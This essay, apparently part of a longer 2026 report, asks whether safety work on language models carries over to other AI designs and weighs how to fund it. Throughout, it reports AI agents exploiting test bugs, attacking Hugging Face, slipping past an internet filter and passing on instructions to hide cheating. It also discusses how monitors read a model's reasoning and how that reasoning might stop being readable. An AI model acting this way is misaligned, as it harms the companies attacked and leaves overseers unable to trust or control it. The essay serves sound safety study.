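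They still don't think the good behaviour of current models shows that general AI will behave well. The danger they have in mind requires three conditions:

- The goal is too complex to specify fully.
- The system has to act in situations that nobody can imitate well in training, where one mistake could be a catastrophe.
- The system is capable enough to make such a mistake.

Few systems have worked under all three conditions, so the record of existing systems is weak evidence about how one that did would behave. A chatbot's polite conversation, for example, doesn't show how it would run an army. Present models are more useful for testing a theory of what goes wrong and why. A researcher might train a small model to hide a goal, then see which methods detect it.

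Nobody can directly test whether current methods would carry over to a later system, since that system doesn't exist. The best available evidence is whether older methods survived the arrival of language models.

### Evaluation and security

Evaluation methods should carry over well because most tests measure what a system does, regardless of its algorithm. AISI's simulated networks would work with any program that can send commands to a computer, and METR could reuse its measurements of how long tasks take people. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, when the leading entries used hand-written programs to search for rules, and researchers later used it unchanged on language models. Methods for designing tests last longer than individual tests, since strong models can score near the maximum on a benchmark within months.

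Testers would probably need to replace their prompting methods and harnesses. A system that kept learning while people used it would cause a more basic problem. AISI can test a language model once and know that every copy starts with the same weights. But a system that keeps learning might pass a test on Monday and learn something dangerous from its users by Friday, so testers would have to keep testing it.

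Security depends even less on the algorithm. Isolating a test network, limiting an agent's passwords and logging its actions would help with any program, and programmers did all three long before language models existed. Safeguards like these failed at OpenAI in July.

Theft might become a bigger problem if general AI comes from a new algorithm. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the weights as well. The weights of a large model fill many disks, but a researcher could memorise a simple new idea and take it elsewhere, even if the weights were secure.

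Existing institutions would still be useful for AI that isn't a language model to the extent that their rules refer to abilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person might need far fewer. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity would still apply, because it is based on what a system can do.

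Experience with auditing would remain useful too. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff access to its premises and researchers similar to what an employee has. What they learn about getting useful evidence from a secretive company should apply to whatever that company builds next. But companies still decide who gets in, which Mother Jones considers far less rigorous than the arrangement for bank examiners.

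### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. One tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise something in the network's internal activity, such as evaluation awareness, which means that the model internally represents its task as a test. A probe could detect this even when the model's answers don't show it.

Findings about a particular model carry over poorly to other models. Even a retrained model of the same design may store the same idea in a different place. The methods used to make those findings carry over better. Researchers developed several of them on networks that classify photographs and later adapted them to language models.

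Interpretability tools would probably still work if the next system were also a neural network, as LeCun expects. Alexander thinks it very likely will be, partly because the brain is a neural network too. A program that made decisions by searching through rules would need different tools, though its rules might be easier to read. Continual learning would make interpretability harder because the network would keep changing, so a probe trained in March might be inaccurate by June.

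### Training for intended behaviour

The main method of training chatbots to behave as intended began with a different kind of system. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A program learned to predict their choices, and its predictions were used as the reward for training the robot. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip. Developers later used the same approach to teach language models to give answers that people prefer.

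The problems with such training have carried over as well. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored well without finishing the race. Ten years later, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests. The two systems have little in common except that developers trained both to score highly, so work on this problem should stay useful for any system that learns from rewards.

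Success with language models may not carry over as well. A language model first learns to imitate what people have written, and much of its decency may come from that. A system that chose its actions only by how well they served an objective would lack that source. It might learn only to seem helpful, if that earned the same reward. Methods that make small adjustments to a fairly decent imitator might fail completely on such a system.

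Language models are already moving somewhat in that direction, because developers now train them much more with reinforcement learning. Work on today's agents therefore probably carries over better than work on the chatbots of 2023.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning is the safety method most likely to disappear if general AI comes from something other than language models. It gave investigators their best evidence of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it works only because the model does much of its reasoning in words.

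Language models reason in readable text partly because of their design. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has to spread a long piece of reasoning over many tokens. A network that passed its intermediate results forward as numbers could reason for just as long without writing anything down. A company might adopt such a design because it was cheaper, without intending to hide anything.

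Even language models' reasoning may not stay readable. Astra already wrote its notes on the ARC games in a dense shorthand. If developers punish a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. Monitoring actions would still work with a different algorithm, but it usually reveals a plan later than reading the reasoning would.

Written reasoning could still matter a great deal if language models help build their successor. People would need to know whether the models' advice about the new system was honest and correct. Even well-meant advice could do harm, because a plausible mistake in a plan for controlling a more powerful system might go unnoticed until the system was running. Methods for catching such mistakes would be useful even if they didn't work on the new system itself.

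## How much priority safety work on present systems should get

Some of today's safety work would probably carry over to a different kind of AI. How much of it people should do also depends on what else they could do with the same money and staff, and on which harms they most want to prevent. There are four broad positions, and their supporters disagree about politics as well as about language models.

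### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton study of reliability, see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations adapt slowly. They distrust policies based on speculative risks, whose probability nobody can estimate from evidence. They particularly dislike attempts to restrict powerful models to a few approved companies, because everyone else would then depend on those companies' safeguards.

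They would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals use emails to trick people into giving up passwords. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether they are selling shoes or stealing passwords. The recipient's email provider can better stop the fraud because it can check the sender and the links.

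The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support, since the company had cancelled the stolen credentials before OpenAI asked. But defenders also need to know what to prepare for, and they learn much of that from tests on current models, so evaluating present systems is partly resilience work. For example, a hospital choosing between replacing old software and hiring more security staff would want to know which attacks AI agents can now carry out.

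Resilience is least useful against harms that people can't undo. Vaccines and hospital beds would reduce deaths in an epidemic, but people would still die before a vaccine was ready. The case for filters in biology rests on harms of this kind, even though nobody can reliably estimate the risk.

### Whether talk of general AI is a diversion

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the whole subject of general AI. In *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), they call the term vague and say it helps technology companies attract money and avoid accountability. They point to a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined general AI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. They also cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who thought people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because general AI would solve climate change.

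The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, adds that the prospect of general AI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. In its view, warnings of catastrophe have much the same effect as promises of abundance, because both portray AI as immensely powerful. The institute says the warnings also encourage an arms race with China, and it compares the present to the 1980s, when the US government, partly out of fear of Japan, spent $1 billion on an ambitious AI programme that failed to meet its goals.

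Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as good only at predicting words, which badly understates what models could do by late 2026. But their argument about priorities doesn't depend on that description, because a model that can prove theorems can still wrongly deny someone a welfare payment. More of the safety work that this debate is usually about wouldn't satisfy them either, since testing whether a model can break into a network doesn't help a worker whose employer uses AI to cut wages.

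Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the diversion claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different risks.

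Reading warnings of catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which is evidence against the view that such warnings are a diversion. Participants also worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines distract the public. They are weaker evidence about governments, because they measured opinions, not budgets or laws. People can worry about two problems at once, but a legislative committee has limited time, so hearings on one problem can leave fewer for the other.

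The policy record is mixed. Hanna and Bender blame promises of general AI for helping to motivate the US House of Representatives to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent source of warnings, publicly opposed the ban. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic published a plan in June 2026 for dealing with job losses, alongside its proposed rules on catastrophic risks. AI Now has a better case on the arms race. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals for safety rules also asked lawmakers to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

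### Preparing for another kind of general AI

People who expect general AI to come from a new algorithm could reach the opposite conclusion to Hanna and Bender's and fund more work on general AI, as long as the work doesn't depend on language models. Steven Byrnes, for example, expects general AI to work more like the brain's learning systems, and he studies how developers could give such a system safe motives.

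Other work does not depend on any particular algorithm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a safety system with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what must not happen, and a program that checks whether the AI's actions comply. For a power grid, the model would predict how the grid responds to each command, and the statement might require the voltage to stay within certain limits. The checker would reject any command without a proof that it kept the voltage within those limits, and it would not need to know how the AI chose the command.

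The argument for funding such work now is that theory can take decades and few people are doing it. If a new algorithm arrived suddenly, researchers would have no time to start from nothing. But without a finished system to test their ideas on, they could spend years on a problem that the real system never has. The three-part approach also has a weakness, which the false proof of P = NP illustrates. A checker can only confirm what someone has stated formally, and an accurate formal model of a city is much harder to write than one of an odd number.

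Research into how a new kind of general AI might work could also help someone build it. A funder would have to judge each project separately, since working out how the brain learns is more likely to help someone build such an AI than studying how to check an AI's commands.

### The case for urgency now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for thinking that present systems already justify slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of badly behaved agents would do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is his own guess, but it could come true without general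 AI.

He also says he rejected a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently as agents, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the critics who dismissed safety work on chatbots in 2023 had a point then, but it no longer applies.

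OpenAI's reports on misbehaving models describe problems that researchers can study now. The company released six in September, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. In one case, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and hide cheating. OpenAI warned that these cases don't show how often models misbehave. But researchers can at least rerun such a model and look for the cause, which they can't do with a hypothetical system.

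The open letter Pacing the Frontier also calls for a slower pace. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of ability. In thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the safety researcher Daniel Eth compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

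Some opponents think even this goes too far. CNA names Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among those who want rapid development to continue. Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI is improving more slowly at real research than on benchmarks, which weakens the first of Amodei's two reasons.

Others doubt that Amodei should have much say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race could end badly but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to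 block dangerous models.

Anthropic's interests are a good reason to want public rules and outside inspectors, but they don't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. People with no shares in an AI company have reached stronger conclusions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and a pause on advanced development until federal rules are in place.

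### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation shows what these disagreements depend on. Suppose a funder has one more dollar to spend and, for now, cares only about making general AI safe. Let *q* be the probability that general AI descends from language models. The carry-over of present-day work is *t1* if it does and *t2* if it doesn't. The funder could instead pay for work that is equally useful whichever route leads to general AI, with a value of *s* per dollar. All three values are on a scale where 1 means the dollar does as much good as it would if the funder could spend it on the finished general system.

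On average, a dollar of present-day work is then worth

*q* × *t1* + (1 − *q*) × *t2*

If *t1* is larger than *t2*, present-day work is the better choice when

*q* > (*s* − *t2*) / (*t1* − *t2*)

Nobody has measured these quantities, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose half of present-day work would carry over to general AI that descends from language models, and a tenth would carry over to any other kind (*t1* = 0.5, *t2* = 0.1). If route-independent work is worth 0.15, present-day work is worth more when *q* is above 12.5%. If route-independent work is worth 0.4, *q* has to be above 75%. Two people who agree completely about language models can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one expects more from theoretical work.

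Expert surveys can't settle the value of *q*. In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, as AI Now reports it, 84% of respondents thought the neural network designs behind large models were insufficient for general AI. The other 16% is probably too low an estimate of *q*, because a design can be insufficient on its own and still be part of the system that succeeds. An estimate of 16% would still favor present-day work in the first case, though not in the second.

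The model also leaves out the possibility that language models help to build a different kind of general AI. Present-day work would be more useful in that case than if language models played no part, because people would need to trust the models' advice. Suppose the carry-over from present-day work would then be 0.3, and the probabilities are 40% that general AI descends from language models, 30% that they help to build something else and 30% that they play no part. A dollar of present-day work is worth 0.32 (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1), compared with 0.26 if we treat the second case like the third.

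Treating all present-day work alike is a more serious simplification. Security measures depend little on the algorithm, so they might have a *t1* of 0.6 and a *t2* of 0.5. They would then be worth more than route-independent work valued at 0.4, even if *q* were zero. Methods for reading a model's written reasoning might have a *t1* of 0.5 but a *t2* of only 0.02, so they would be worth more than 0.4 only if *q* were above 79%. A critic who is sure that language models are a dead end could therefore want less spent on these methods and more on security.

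Timing also favours safety work on present systems. If general AI comes from language models, it may come soon, so work on them is urgent. If it needs an algorithm that is twenty years away, funders can pay for work on it later, when they will know more. The exception is theoretical work that would take those twenty years to mature.

### Adding present harms and diminishing returns

Present-day work can also prevent harm before general AI arrives. Let *h* be the value of that benefit per dollar, minus any similar benefit from the alternative. Present-day work then wins when *q* exceeds (*s* − *t2* − *h*) / (*t1* − *t2*). With *t1* and *t2* still at 0.5 and 0.1, the results are:

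| Value of route-independent work (*s*) | Present harms prevented (*h*) | *q* needed for present-day work to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0% |

Much of the dispute is about *h*. Amodei thinks it is large and growing. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably give a low figure for safeguards inside a model and a higher one for defences elsewhere, such as an email provider's filters. Hanna and Bender would want to know whose harms the funder counts. A value of zero is hard to defend, since agents have already broken into real companies.

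So far the model gives all the money to one side. This is unrealistic, because the first million dollars in a neglected field usually achieves more than the hundredth. If each doubling of spending in a field instead adds the same amount of value, the best split is proportional to the fields' values in the model. With *q* at 50% and no present harms, present-day work has a value of 0.3. It should get 67% of the money if route-independent work is worth 0.15 (0.3/0.45), and 43% if that work is worth 0.4 (0.3/0.7). The simple rule would have given present-day work everything in the first case and nothing in the second.

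Opinions about *q* also matter less. If route-independent work is worth 0.4, someone who puts *q* at 10% should give 26% of the money to present-day work, and someone who puts *q* at 90% should give 53%. They would still disagree about the budget, but neither could justify cutting the other side's work entirely.

The value of another dollar also depends on what others already fund. If present-day work, worth 0.3, had 95% of the money and route-independent work, worth 0.4, had the other 5%, the next dollar would achieve about 25 times as much in route-independent work ((0.4/5)/(0.3/95)). This is the best argument for the third position, because people can accept it even if they think language models are the most likely route. But money may not be what limits a field. If only a few dozen people can do useful theory, doubling their budget won't double their results.

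Safety work on present systems also produces information. OpenAI argued in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) that studying safety in existing systems could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. If tests show that a method fails whenever researchers change a network's design, a funder can lower *t2* and move the money elsewhere.

### Tying effort to measured ability

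Capability thresholds let people who disagree about *q* agree on what to do. A company decides in advance which safeguards each level of dangerous ability requires, and must have them in place before it goes further with a model that may have reached that level. If critics are right that models lack an ability, the models won't reach the threshold, and the company will have spent little beyond the cost of the tests.

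OpenAI used its policy this way when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Axios reported that the company would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cybersecurity abilities.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February by dropping its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company could reasonably argue that stopping alone would let a less careful rival overtake it. But if three companies are level, none has a significant lead, so none stops, even if all three would prefer to stop together.

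Legislation could solve that problem by binding all of them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for such legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. InfoCom reports that the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. The pacing rule would let the government block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

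Thresholds depend on reliable measurement. Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, although both had seen the company's evidence. Common Dreams also reports on an essay in which Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists and regulators can't yet reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They warn that companies could use official approval as cover to carry on as before.

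Companies can also write a report that satisfies the law without changing what they do. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it treats as its real policy. He supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how to write a rule that a determined company couldn't game.

Because a model's ability is hard to measure, lawmakers often use a substitute, such as the computing power used to train it. The rules Anthropic proposed in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants to base the thresholds on ability later, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

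OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the power of the average penalty in training. An average penalty of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. But thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from training after the base model stage, so a threshold based on perplexity would have missed it.

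A single number is unlikely to work for systems whose abilities are so uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead. A profile would be a better basis for thresholds, since a model can be poor at law and still dangerous in cybersecurity.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did slow some of their work in 2026, mostly after something went wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks while it improved its security and monitoring. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI went further in late September, pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around a filter and contacted an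 outside chatbot.

Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. InfoCom reports that the company moved the pretraining of its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a leading model before using it for research on later ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

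These are short delays. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in 14 days. These figures are upper limits on what a delay would hold back, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically.

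### How much safety work companies do

OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase came from new staff and from researchers who moved over from other work, and it sped up markedly after the July attack. That timing suggests that the attack did more to increase safety work than any threshold had.

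A percentage increase doesn't show how large the effort is. If all research time at a company grew by 30% over the same period, a 77% rise in safety research time would take safety from 5% of the total to 6.8%, or from 20% to about 27%. Workweeks also leave out computing power, which matters more as agents do more of the research. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that OpenAI's monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks.

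Dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and the company says more than 100 others will follow. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Mowshowitz welcomes this but thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

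These figures don't show whether managers act on what safety staff find. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October because he thought the companies were not nearly careful enough. He isn't especially worried about human extinction, and his complaint was about everyday carelessness. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the company already had people who could spot the problem but needed someone with the authority to stop the tests.
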